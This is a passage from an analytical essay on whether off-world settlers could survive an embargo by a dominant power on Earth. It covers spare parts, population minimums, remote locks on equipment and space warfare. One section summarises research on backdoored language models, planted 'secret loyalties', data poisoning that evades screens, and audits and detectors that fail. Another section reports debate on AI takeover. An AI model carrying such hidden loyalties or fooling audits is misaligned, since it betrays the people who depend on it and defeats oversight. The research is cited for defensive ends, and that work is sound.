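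*Comments on the MIT Assessment of the Mars One Plan*, a NASA response to a study of a Dutch company's proposed Mars colony, notes that growing food there would take more mass than sending it from Earth. A mission planner would therefore send packaged meals, but settlers who feared an embargo would have good reason to take a farm despite the extra mass.

### Why spare parts set the limit

Recycling depends on machines that break down. Owens and de Weck report that the space station's managers keep over 13 tonnes of spare parts in orbit and nearly 18 tonnes ready on the ground. They cite an estimate that the crew would use less than 5% of the spares carried for unexpected repairs. The station carries these spares because nobody can predict which machine will fail.

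If a part will fail *m* times on average before the next delivery, and failures happen at random, then the chance that *n* spares are enough is

*e*<sup>−*m*</sup> × (1 + *m* + *m*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *m*<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*!)

Suppose a habitat has 100 kinds of essential part, and each fails once on average. One spare is enough for any given part 74% of the time, but the habitat needs all 100 parts to work. For a 99% chance of never running short, it must carry six spares of each, or 600 in total, though the crew will use only about 100. A large settlement needs fewer spares per machine because its total number of failures is proportionally more predictable. If it ran 100 copies of each machine, it would expect 100 failures of each part and need about 140 spares of each to be equally safe.

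The failure rates are also uncertain, because engineers have run only a few copies of most of these machines. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in Mission Supportability Assessment* (Owens, de Weck and colleagues, 2017) calculated the spares that life support would need on a 1,100-day Mars mission. A stock calculated as if the best estimate of each failure rate were exact had less than a one in ten chance of meeting the safety target.

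Some equipment fails in ways nobody expected. The station's urine processor broke down because astronauts lose bone in weightlessness, and the extra calcium in their urine formed solid deposits. In August 2023, a leak alarm shut down the brine unit, but the crew found no leak. The sensor had corroded, and *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* describes plans to launch a replacement from Earth.

Settlers could carry raw material and make parts as needed, so one stock of metal or plastic could cover many different failures. This would help most with simple parts. *Supportability for Beyond Low Earth Orbit Missions* (Cirillo, Goodliff and colleagues, 2011) explains that casings and mountings account for much of a unit's weight but rarely fail. Electronic cards, motors, switches and seals fail more often, and the paper concluded that manufacturing in space probably could not fix the most likely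 failures. Printers have improved since then, but a printer that makes brackets still cannot make a computer chip. The machines that print the most advanced chips contain more than 100,000 parts. Older kinds of chip are easier to make, but still need very pure silicon and chemicals.

Chips are light, so settlers could bring enough for decades. Seals and insulation are bulkier, and making them usually requires carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. According to Quillette, the Moon also lacks the concentrated ores that water and other natural processes left on Earth and, it argues, on Mars. Lunar rock contains plenty of iron, aluminium and silicon, but extracting them would take more energy and equipment than extracting them from concentrated ores.

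### How many people would it take?

Published estimates of the smallest viable settlement range from 22 people to a billion, mainly because they answer different questions.

The lowest figure comes from a 2023 simulation of a Mars mining outpost, which tested how many people could cope with stress and accidents. The simulation assumed regular deliveries. Universe Today quoted a comment that anyone who can send people to Mars once should be able to send supply shuttles many times, but settlers under embargo could not count on those shuttles.

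Researchers have estimated how many people a group needs to have children for generations without dangerous inbreeding. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 could be enough for a voyage of 6,300 years if the crew followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 in 2014, so that people could choose partners more freely and the population could survive a disaster. Frozen sperm and embryos could add genetic diversity with far fewer people on board.

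Labour sets a different minimum. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Jean-Marc Salotti compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers have. For Mars, his answer is 110 people, as Gough (2020), in *Study finds the minimum number of Martian settlers for survival is 110*, reported. A simplified version shows why there is a threshold at all. Some work, such as running an oxygen plant, takes about the same time for ten people as for a hundred. If this shared work takes *F* hours a year, each person can work *a* hours, and each person adds *v* hours of further work, then

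minimum population = *F* / (*a* − *v*)

If a settlement requires 110,000 hours of shared work, and each person can work 2,000 hours but adds 1,000 hours of work, the minimum population is 110 people. These inputs are illustrative and were chosen to match Salotti's result. The minimum depends heavily on what the settlers consider necessary, and a group content with simple tools could do without much of modern industry.

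Estimates of the population needed rise steeply when a settlement must also make modern technology. Musk has long spoken of a million people on Mars. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking* describes how Cannon and Britt modelled growth towards that number, starting with about 12 people, with ships bringing 100 to 200 passengers each every 26 months. They found that settlers could obtain energy, water, oxygen and building material locally, but food would be harder. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining present-day technology takes between 100 million and a billion people, including everyone who trains, feeds and supplies the specialists.

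| Estimate | People | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mining outpost simulation | 22 | A stable crew, with deliveries from Earth |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Genetic health under strict breeding rules |
| Salotti | 110 | Enough working hours to survive |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Genetic health with a margin for disaster |
| Musk | 1 million | A self-sustaining city |
| Stross | 100 million–1 billion | All of today's technology |

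A settlement would have to meet all of these requirements, so the largest one that applies sets its minimum population. For a settlement that depends on electronics, the largest is the industrial requirement, which is also the least certain because nobody has measured how few people could run a deliberately simplified industry.

### *A City on Mars* and its critics

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, supported space settlement when they began their 2023 book *A City on Mars*, but were sceptical by the time they finished it. They argue that nobody knows enough about pregnancy and childhood in low gravity, that closed ecosystems haven't been shown to work at the necessary scale, and that an independent economy would need a very large population. They think small early settlements would depend on Earth for generations, and recommend doing the research and resolving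 the legal questions first, then sending many people together.

The National Space Society, an American group that promotes settlement, published a long reply by Skran (2024), *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*. Skran argues that technologies do not develop by themselves while people wait for them. He points to SpaceX's Starlink satellites to show how much can change once firms try to make money in space. He also fears that war, disaster or loss of interest could end the chance to settle space. Nobody knows when that might happen, so waiting risks missing the chance.

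Skran disagrees with the Weinersmiths mostly about what to do now, and largely agrees with them about the timescale. He proposes ten years to build a self-supporting economy in low Earth orbit and another 50 to extend it to the Moon. Settlements that still depended on Earth would follow, and an independent civilisation only hundreds of years later. On either view, if AI made one power dominant within decades, that power would have centuries in which to cut off the settlers' supplies.

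### SpaceX's self-growing Moon city

SpaceX's timetable is much shorter. For years Musk spoke of putting a million people on Mars by 2050. Early in 2026 he shifted his focus to the Moon and announced plans for a "self-growing city" there in less than ten years. Zimmerman (2026) reported in July, in *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, that Musk still hoped to start sending material to Mars within seven years. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told Zimmerman that robots would build the settlement before any humans arrived.

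On a call with investors in August, Musk said that robots would help build factories on the Moon "faster than you think". *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac) notes that his timelines do not always hold up, but quotes a construction scientist who thinks lunar manufacturing makes sense. NASA plans to complete its own permanent base, with a nuclear reactor, by 2032. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) describes SpaceX factories that would make AI satellites and an electromagnetic launcher that would throw them into space. This would be a large industry, but it would supply a computing business on Earth, and it could grow for years without making things settlers need, such as water filters and medicine.

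No one has launched any part of the city. Both of Starship's orbital flights stayed close to Earth. The first delivered Starlink satellites but ended early for safety reasons, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026).

The Moon may also have too little water for a big city. Rabie (2026), in *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years*, reports a study that assumed a billion tonnes of ice at the poles, though the real amount could be 20 to 30 times smaller. A million people would use it up in a little over two years, or in just over a century if they recycled 98%. A village of 1,000 to 10,000 people could last for several centuries.

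Those results imply that each person uses more than a tonne of water a day, hundreds of times NASA's allowance for an astronaut. The city would therefore have to use most of its water for something other than drinking and washing. Recycling 99.8% of its water instead of 98% would cut losses to a tenth, so the same ice would last ten times as long.

### Could robots replace most of the settlers?

Robots could greatly reduce the labour minimum. In the example that gave 110 people, the minimum would fall to six if machines did 90% of both the shared work and the work that each person adds. AI systems could also supply the knowledge of thousands of specialists, and the need for those specialists is much of the reason Stross's number is so large. The genetic minimum would stay the same, although frozen embryos could help a settlement meet it.

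The robots would also need maintenance, and they contain the motors, seals and electronics that are hardest to make. Without supplies from Earth, the machines would have to build copies of themselves. A 1980 NASA study described a 100-tonne lunar factory that could build a copy of itself in a year. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues estimated that about 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over some 20 years, could start an industry that eventually needed nothing from Earth. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth.

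A factory that can make nearly all of its own parts is still vulnerable to an embargo on the rest. Suppose each 100-tonne copy needs four tonnes of imported electronics. Starting from one factory, ten yearly doublings would produce 1,024 factories, and the last doubling alone would use about 2,000 tonnes of imports. An embargo would stop the growth at once, and the existing factories would wear out as their electronics failed.

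Automation could let a small group survive alone without making it any stronger relative to the power it had fled. That power would have the same machines and far more of them. If it started with a million times the settlers' industry and both sides doubled every year, it would still have a million times as much after ten years. The settlers would also have to trust their robots' software.

### How long could a settlement hold out?

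A dominant power might not need to attack a settlement that relied on it for supplies. According to an opinion article in Scientific American, stopping supply missions might be the only way for a government to enforce its laws on Mars, and doing so could kill the whole colony. In *How to Industrialize Mars* (2018), the physicist Casey Handmer predicts that complete isolation would kill an early settlement within months or years. As local industry grew, the settlement could survive longer without supplies, and eventually indefinitely.

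A version of the earlier formula for endurance shows how. If a settlement uses an amount *U* of something each year and makes a share *f* of it locally, then

endurance = usable reserve / (*U* × (1 − *f*))

A two-year reserve of an item lasts two years if the settlement makes none of what it uses, 20 years if it makes 90% and 200 years if it makes 99%. How long the settlement survives still depends on which essential item runs out first. The reserves in this table are assumptions, chosen to show what changes as a settlement becomes more independent.

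| Settlement | What it makes | Reserve at full use | What runs out first | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied outpost | Recycled air and water | 6 months of food and parts | Food or a vital part | 6 months |
| Mars base stocked for one missed delivery | Recycled air and water | 26 months of food and parts | Food or a vital part | About 2 years |
| Farming settlement | 90% of its food | 2 years of food, 5 of parts | Parts; food would last 20 years | 5 years |
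| Industrial settlement | All food and medicines, 90% of mechanical parts, no electronics | 2 years of mechanical parts, 30 of electronics | Mechanical parts | 20 years |
| Self-sufficient settlement | Everything essential | Any | Nothing | No limit |

Settlers could stretch these times by rationing, closing part of the habitat or taking parts from idle machines. A single unexpected fault might shorten them by using up the whole stock of one part. A power could also keep sending food and withhold only electronics, which would look more humane and work more slowly.

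Settlers on Mars would have to decide whether to give in long before anything ran out. If the farming settlement surrendered just after a departure date, the next ship would leave Earth about 26 months later and take up to nine months to arrive, so help might not come for 35 months. If its food or air would run out after its fifth year, the settlement might have to surrender as early as its third to be sure of help in time, depending on how the dates fell. A settlement on the Moon, three days from Earth, could wait until almost the last week before its supplies ran out.

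## Could settlers trust AI and software made on Earth?

Robots could let a settlement manage with far fewer people, but those people would then depend on whoever wrote the robots' software and on the makers of the AI that ran the air plant, read medical scans or designed a replacement pump. Almost all of this software would come from Earth, where a dominant power could have written it, altered it or pressured its makers.

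### Why the AI would have to run locally

Flight controllers on Earth watch over the International Space Station day and night and help the crew deal with faults. They could not do this for Mars in an emergency. Air leaks into a vacuum at roughly 200 cubic metres per second for each square metre of hole, so

share of the air left = *e*<sup>−200 × *A* × *t* / *V*</sup>

where *A* is the area of the hole in square metres, *t* the time in seconds and *V* the volume of the cabin in cubic metres. A hole five centimetres across would let 30% of the air out of a 100-cubic-metre cabin in about 90 seconds. A call to Earth would take at least six minutes to bring an answer, and by then three-quarters of the air would be gone.

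A simple pressure switch could close the door in time. AI would matter more afterwards, for work such as treating the injured and designing a repair. A thousand settlers might include several doctors, but not a specialist in every disease, and they would be just as short of engineers. AI could fill many of these gaps and direct the construction robots. On the Moon, settlers could use AI on Earth with a delay of a few seconds, unless somebody cut the link. On Mars, an AI that guided a surgeon or a digging machine would have to run on the settlers' own computers.

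The delay also limits what a government on Earth can command. The Space Review essay *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that a rule from Earth means little if it arrives after the emergency has passed. But a power could put its rules into the software before the settlers left. The essay suggests that embargoes might work "through expired access keys rather than naval patrols".

### Switching machines off from a distance

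Ukraine's armed forces rely on Starlink for communications and for controlling drones. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) relays a Reuters report that Musk ordered staff to cut the service over parts of the country in September 2022. According to the report, surveillance drones lost their connection, as did artillery units that used it to aim. SpaceX disputed the report.

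The restrictions of October 2026 were more selective. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones using Starshield, Starlink's military version, began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour on 14 October. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later, and several operations failed.

Accounts conflict over who decided to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX's satellite network. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites unnamed sources for the claim in its title. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) adds that one senior official said the president did not give the order. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk.

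It was also unclear when the restrictions would end. President Trump said they were over, but Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026) reported continuing disruption on 23 October. *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026) reported that service was back a day later. By 12 November, President Zelenskyy was telling European leaders about further limits (Jewett, 2026, *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access*). Settlers in the same position might not know whom to bargain with, and a power could slow their machines just enough to win a concession without killing anyone.

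Remote locks also work on heavy equipment. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves could not use it because somebody had locked it remotely.

Settlers could block a command from Earth by disconnecting the antenna, but that would not disable a lock already in a machine's software. In December 2018, an expired digital certificate in Ericsson's network software accidentally cut off mobile data for some 32 million people in Britain. In Poland, an independent repair company hired hackers to find out why some trains would not start after it had serviced them. In 2023 the hackers reported finding code that disabled trains after they had spent time at independent workshops. The manufacturer, Newag, denied putting it there.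 The railway could run other trains in the meantime, but a habitat might have only one air plant.

### Refusing updates, or accepting them

Software needs updates as people find faults in it and connect new equipment to it. A supplier can withhold these updates and cut off any service that runs on its own computers. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Settlers who had rejected the authority of the supplier's government would have no such court to turn to.

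Updates can also let an attacker in. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in an update to network software made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the update. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. Settlers could test each update on a spare computer first, which would catch obvious faults but might miss code that does nothing until a certain date.

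Settlers could also stop updating their software altogether. Known faults would be much less dangerous in a habitat with no data link to Earth, because few outsiders could exploit them. But the habitat would also miss out on Earth's new medical knowledge and engineering designs, unless people read them and entered them by hand.

### Chips and export controls

Chips are light enough for settlers to bring a large stock, but AI processors wear out. Meta, which trained one of its models on 16,384 of them in 2024, recorded 220 faults in the processors or their memory over 54 days. If every fault had meant a lost processor, the loss would have been about 9% a year. With a yearly loss rate *r*,

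share still working after *t* years = (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If 9% of the settlers' working chips failed each year, half would be gone in a little over seven years and 85% in twenty. At 2% a year, a third would be gone in twenty years. The rate may be closer to 2% for settlers who ran their chips gently and kept spares switched off, although radiation could raise it.

Governments already restrict access to these chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to get computing power without importing the chips, so the rule depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are. A similar rule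 could stop dissidents from renting computers before they left Earth. American regulations do not count launching something into space as an export in itself, but settlers who declared independence could become foreign customers for every later shipment.

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft restricts the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites and apps. Settlers on Mars would need the models deployed there, because using them on Earth through a website or app would involve a delay of at least six minutes. The draft exempts technology already released as open source, so settlers could still legally take many Chinese models with them.

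### Whose side is the model on?

A US court has accepted that a developer's influence over its own models can be a security risk. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* reports that the US government designated Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. In August, another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

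The ruling does not show that Anthropic ever tampered with anything, but its reasoning would apply even more strongly to settlers, because the Pentagon can buy its AI from someone else.

The worst case for settlers would be a model that secretly worked for the power they had fled. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish two versions. In a basic backdoor, a trigger sets off behaviour that somebody planted during training. In a sophisticated secret loyalty, the model secretly schemes on someone's behalf in many situations, without needing a trigger. They considered basic backdoors already feasible, and thought current models lacked the abilities needed for the sophisticated kind but might acquire them in the near future.

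A model may also favour its maker even if nobody planned it. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Claude rated the AI investment bubble as less likely to burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, its maker, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI.

Developers screen training data partly to keep harmful behaviour out of their models. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would pass such a screen and still corrupt a small research model. It succeeded when given enough attempts. The test favoured the attacker because Claude could practise against the screen, and Anthropic also uses other defences. But a state that wanted to corrupt a model could also make many attempts, and it might control the screen itself.

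Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in almost none of the others. Tests of the models' responses did not reliably reveal it unless the tester already knew which politician to ask about.

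Settlers fleeing a dominant power would probably know whom to ask an AI about. This knowledge helped somewhat in the experiment, where direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of attempts on the three main models. A persistent questioner would probably have found it. But the same tests found nothing in a model whose training data contained only a small share of planted examples. A monitor that read the training data could pick out planted examples even when they were rare, though with less precision. Settlers who received only the finished model would not have that data.

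### Inheriting a model they cannot retrain

The surest way to remove a planted loyalty would be to train a new model on trusted data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, one processor would take about 950 years, and a settlement with 100 processors would need about nine and a half years if they did nothing else. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so settlers could easily have enough processors to run a model but too few to train a replacement.

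Settlers could afford to give an AI made on Earth some extra training, but could not rely on that to make it safe. Anthropic says that in its 2024 "sleeper agent" experiments, deception survived its best efforts at safety training. Mixing trusted data into a suspect collection before training might make things worse. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

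Years of good service would not prove that a system could be trusted either. If a system does a job *N* times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*, or one in a thousand after 3,000 successful runs. But this holds only if future runs take place under the same conditions as past ones. A model trained to act against the settlers when they declared independence would have a perfect record until then. They could stage a false declaration to test it, but the test would work only if they had guessed the trigger correctly.

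### What would make the machines safer?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can copy and run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Once settlers had a copy, nobody on Earth could switch it off or refuse to renew a licence, but they would still need chips to run it on, and they could not assume that it was neutral. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on programming tasks. It wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, and 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this, but a habitat's life support is also an industrial control system, and the settlement might also be politically sensitive.

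Using several suppliers would help if their faults were independent. Suppose that settlers take three models, act only when two agree, and think that each has a 10% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two are is

3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup> = 2.8%

If there is also a 5% chance that one power has corrupted all three, the total rises to about 7.7%. Rival countries could supply reasonably independent models today. Once a dominant power controlled every supplier, a second or third model would add little protection. Settlers should therefore collect their models early, even though earlier models would be less capable.

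Making chips locally would end the dependence on imports, but probably only for simple chips at first. Simple chips can do a lot, and the computer that guided the Apollo landings had only about four kilobytes of working memory. But that computer could not have run a modern AI model, so settlers would still have to ration their imported processors. The tools for designing and programming chips would also come from Earth. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, can insert a backdoor into other programs. It can also add the code that does this to new versions of itself, even if their source code is clean.

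For life support, the best protection may be equipment that needs no AI. A spring-loaded valve can release excess pressure, and a fixed circuit can keep an airlock's outer door shut while the inner door is open. An AI could then suggest settings but could not push the air outside safe limits. This is a form of what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which means assuming that a model might be compromised and trying to block harmful actions as they happen. But such equipment cannot check whether a medical diagnosis is honest or a new pressure wall is strong enough. The settlement would also have to train people to run the plant by hand, which would use up some of the labour that AI was meant to save.

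Removing a bad model would leave its earlier work in place. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised programming AI that writes subtly flawed software for nine months before anyone notices. Its users then have to rewrite everything because they cannot tell which parts are safe. If settlers had enough programmers, they could limit the damage by keeping the original life-support code and having people check every change to it.

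With open weights, settlers could also inspect the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Anthropic reports that simple detectors based on this activity could identify when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger caution that the method might not work on a model trained to resist it. Anthropic has also released 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for testing such methods. Settlers could practise on models like these before they left, but a model that passed every known test could still have a hidden loyalty that its maker had designed to evade those tests.

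### Would a settlement built by AI be a refuge from AI?

Contributors to an online forum have debated whether space settlements could protect people from gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. One contributor thought they could, because a small group that founded its own settlement would start out in control of it, and a few people with a shared culture could agree on limits to AI more easily than a large society could. AI could also make independence possible much sooner by helping to build the settlement while humans could still pay for it. On this view, the opportunity to leave begins as AI becomes useful and ends when people have lost too much power to go.

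Critics replied that a hostile AI takeover would not stay on Earth, and that truly independent settlements were decades away. One accepted that AI could speed up construction, but argued that whatever disempowers people on Earth could also disempower settlers who depend on AI. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* doubted that every misaligned AI would hunt down small groups of humans, but noted that sending a killer probe is far easier than sending a colony.

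The critics are right that distance does not make the risks independent when Earth and the settlement run the same models. But part of the pressure behind gradual disempowerment comes from competition, since a firm or state that refuses to automate can lose to one that does. An isolated settlement with no close rivals could more easily decide to keep people in charge. It would need trained people for the jobs it took back from AI, though, and a settlement of a few dozen people that had automated nearly everything might not have them. A small population could also be easier for an AI to manipulate, especially if everyone took advice from the same model.

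The settlers' best chance would be to use AI heavily during construction and then reduce its role while they still knew how to do the work themselves. They would have to plan for this before leaving, by taking more people than the AI's estimate and choosing machines that those people could repair.

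## Could a settlement defend itself against a power on Earth?

Settlers who trusted their machines could still be attacked from outside. Nobody has fought a war in space, and no country has openly destroyed another's satellite. Arguments about how such a war would go are based on physics, a few weapons tests and comparisons with war at sea.

### What height gives an attacker

Armies like hills because soldiers on top can see further and shoot downwards. In space, the equivalent of high ground is a position higher up a gravity well, the region around a planet or moon that takes energy to climb out of. Everett Dolman's *Astropolitik* (2002), which applies the geopolitics of sea power to space, describes Earth's well as 22 times as deep as the Moon's. Settlers on the Moon could therefore throw a rock at Earth using about 3 megajoules per kilogram, and it would reach the top of the atmosphere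 with about 62. Throwing a rock from Earth to the Moon would take about 62 megajoules per kilogram, and it would land with only about 3.

Dolman cites the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, who pointed out in 1981 that a craft higher up also has more time to notice an attack and react.

These advantages have limits. Earth's air burns up small rocks, so settlers would need large ones to do any harm, while the Moon has no air to protect them. A lunar settlement is also near the top of Earth's gravity well but at the bottom of the Moon's, so a power with armed craft in lunar orbit would have the advantage of height. A free-floating habitat avoids this problem but has no ground to hide under. *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a 2002 study from the American research organisation RAND, lists predictable orbits, expense and the large numbers needed as drawbacks of weapons in orbit.

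### Does control of Earth orbit give control of everything beyond?

Dolman argues that a power could dominate near-Earth space by controlling low Earth orbit. He builds on the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who argued that a navy could dominate the oceans by holding a few narrow straits. Fuel is so scarce in space that ships will keep to the routes between stable orbits that use the least of it, and every route from Earth passes through low orbit. *Critical astropolitics*, by Havercroft and Duvall, quotes Dolman's summary, which begins "Who controls low-earth orbit controls near-Earth space" and extends that chain of control to the destiny of humankind.

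*In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) explains that Dolman wanted the United States to withdraw from treaties that restrict its activities in space, put lasers and other weapons in orbit, and control access to space, letting others through to trade. Dolman trusted American checks and balances to prevent abuse. Burris (2013), a US Air Force major, called the proposal a "disquieting nostrum".

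Deudney replies that rival states would sabotage such a system or build their own. If it succeeded, he expects a world hierarchy that tends towards totalitarian rule. His first objection doesn't apply if the power in orbit has no rivals left, and the hierarchy he expects is the kind of power settlers would be fleeing.

Bleddyn Bowen, a British scholar of space warfare, rejects the description of space as high ground. He says the phrase means little more than a place with some advantage, and that armies often lose despite holding good positions. In 1870 the Prussians went around the French positions. He compares Earth orbit to a coastline, because weapons on land can reach it, and an enemy who cannot hit a satellite can attack its ground station instead. The E-International Relations review of his book *War in Space* notes that he does not extend this comparison to interplanetary space.

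Bowen (2017) has wars on Earth in mind in *From the sea... to outer space*, but his argument also matters for settlers. He describes an ocean as distant and isolated, and says that only a presence there can control it. If interplanetary space is more like an ocean, a power that holds low orbit can stop people from leaving Earth but must still send ships to Mars to threaten those who have already gone. Bowen treats command of space as a matter of degree that includes using space and denying it to others. Settlers would only need to make the space around their home too dangerous for hostile ships, which they could do without commanding the solar system.

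### What a projectile does to a habitat

A fast object needs no explosive, because

energy = ½ × mass × speed<sup>2</sup>

A one-kilogram object moving at 10 kilometres per second has 50 megajoules of kinetic energy, about the energy of 12 kilograms of TNT. At twice that speed, it has the energy of about 48 kilograms of TNT.

A settlement would be an easy target in several ways. Its people would live behind pressurised walls at only a few sites, and a hit on a landing pad could cut a long supply line. A hole would kill less quickly in a larger room because the air would take longer to escape. By the formula used earlier for air leaks, a one-square-metre hole would let half the air out of a 100-cubic-metre cabin in a third of a second. In a hall of a million cubic metres, it would take almost an hour, long enough for people to reach the next compartment.

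Settlers would also struggle to hide. The thousand people in the earlier example needed 12 megawatts to grow their food, and nearly all of that becomes heat they must radiate away. At room temperature, a good radiator sheds about 460 watts per square metre, so they would need about 26,000 square metres of radiator, nearly four football pitches. A free-floating habitat near Earth would give off about as much heat as a dark asteroid 110 metres across, and astronomers already find asteroids that small.

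Building underground would help a great deal. In March 2013 a rock of about 40 kilograms hit the Moon at about 25 kilometres per second, with the energy of three tonnes of TNT. It left a crater 18 metres wide and probably about four metres deep. Crater depth grows roughly with the cube root of energy, so reaching people 40 metres down, ten times as deep, would take about a thousand times the energy. An attacker would need about 250 tonnes of metal travelling at 10 kilometres per second, or a small nuclear weapon.

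But the attacker could instead hit equipment that the settlers cannot bury, such as radiators, solar panels and airlocks. Large, thin equipment would be harder to wreck than it looks. The Space Studies Institute's *Military Implications of an SPS*, which considers attacks on giant solar power satellites, points out that most projectiles would pass straight through them and that the fragments would endanger the attackers too.

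Spreading settlers across many habitats also improves the odds that some survive. If an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each habitat, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 65% with ten habitats and 99.5% with fifty. The survivors would have to manage without whatever the destroyed habitats had supplied.

### How much warning would settlers get?

The times in this table assume a straight path when the target is closest to Earth. Real flights follow longer, curved routes, and no existing rocket could accelerate a weapon to 100 kilometres per second.

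| Target | Weapon at 10 km/s | Weapon at 100 km/s | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 40 seconds | 4 seconds | about a thousandth of a second |
| Moon | 11 hours | about an hour | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 64 days | 6 days | 3 minutes |
| Main-belt asteroid | 6 months | 19 days | 9 minutes |

A laser gives no warning, since its light arrives as soon as any news of the firing. But the beam spreads out on the way:

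width of the spot ≈ 2.4 × wavelength × distance / width of the mirror

A 10-megawatt infrared laser with a ten-metre mirror would light a spot 94 metres wide on the Moon about as brightly as sunlight does. On Mars the spot would be 13 kilometres wide and the beam far too weak to do damage. Bowen mentions this loss of focus in *High Ground or High Fantasy* (Goswami, Bowen and Wilson, 2024), a debate about the military value of the space around the Moon.

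Settlers could use the warning to move people underground or, in a free-floating habitat, to dodge. With 11 hours' notice, changing a habitat's velocity by 2.6 centimetres per second would move it a kilometre out of the path of an unguided projectile. A guided one could follow, but it would have to survive whatever the settlers threw in its path. An approaching warship would also be vulnerable, since a kilogram of gravel could destroy it in a fast collision.

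### Destroying a settlement or occupying it

A missile can hit the Moon at full speed, but a troopship has to slow down to land. Slowing by 2.5 kilometres per second with an ordinary chemical engine burns fuel equal to about half of the ship's arriving mass. On a nine-month flight to Mars, a thousand soldiers would eat about 645 tonnes of packaged food by NASA's allowance, more than four Starship loads. The flight could also weaken them. Dolman notes that cosmonauts who returned from a few months in orbit could not walk unaided. On arrival, the soldiers would have to fight through airlocks against people who had known for months that they were coming.

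A conflict is defence-dominant when holding something takes far fewer resources than taking it. A fight to occupy a well-prepared settlement with human soldiers would probably be defence-dominant, but an attack meant to destroy an exposed one would not. A power that only wanted to kill the settlers might need just a few hits. If it wanted their factories or ice, it would have to be much more careful, though it could still threaten to destroy the settlement unless they let its officials in.

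### What today's weapons can reach

The United States, China, India and Russia have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. China's interception in 2007 left more than 3,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. It was the highest of these interceptions, at about 850 kilometres up, and the Moon is about 450 times further away.

Military planners have begun to consider operations farther from Earth. In the 2024 debate, Namrata Goswami argued that the US Space Force should prepare for operations near the Moon. She cited a 2020 agreement in which the force and NASA anticipated extending the force's reach from about 36,000 kilometres to about 438,000, just beyond the Moon, but she warned that the force could not yet track activity there. She described modest proposals for about 200 extra people over five years and $250 million, less than 1% of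 the force's yearly budget.

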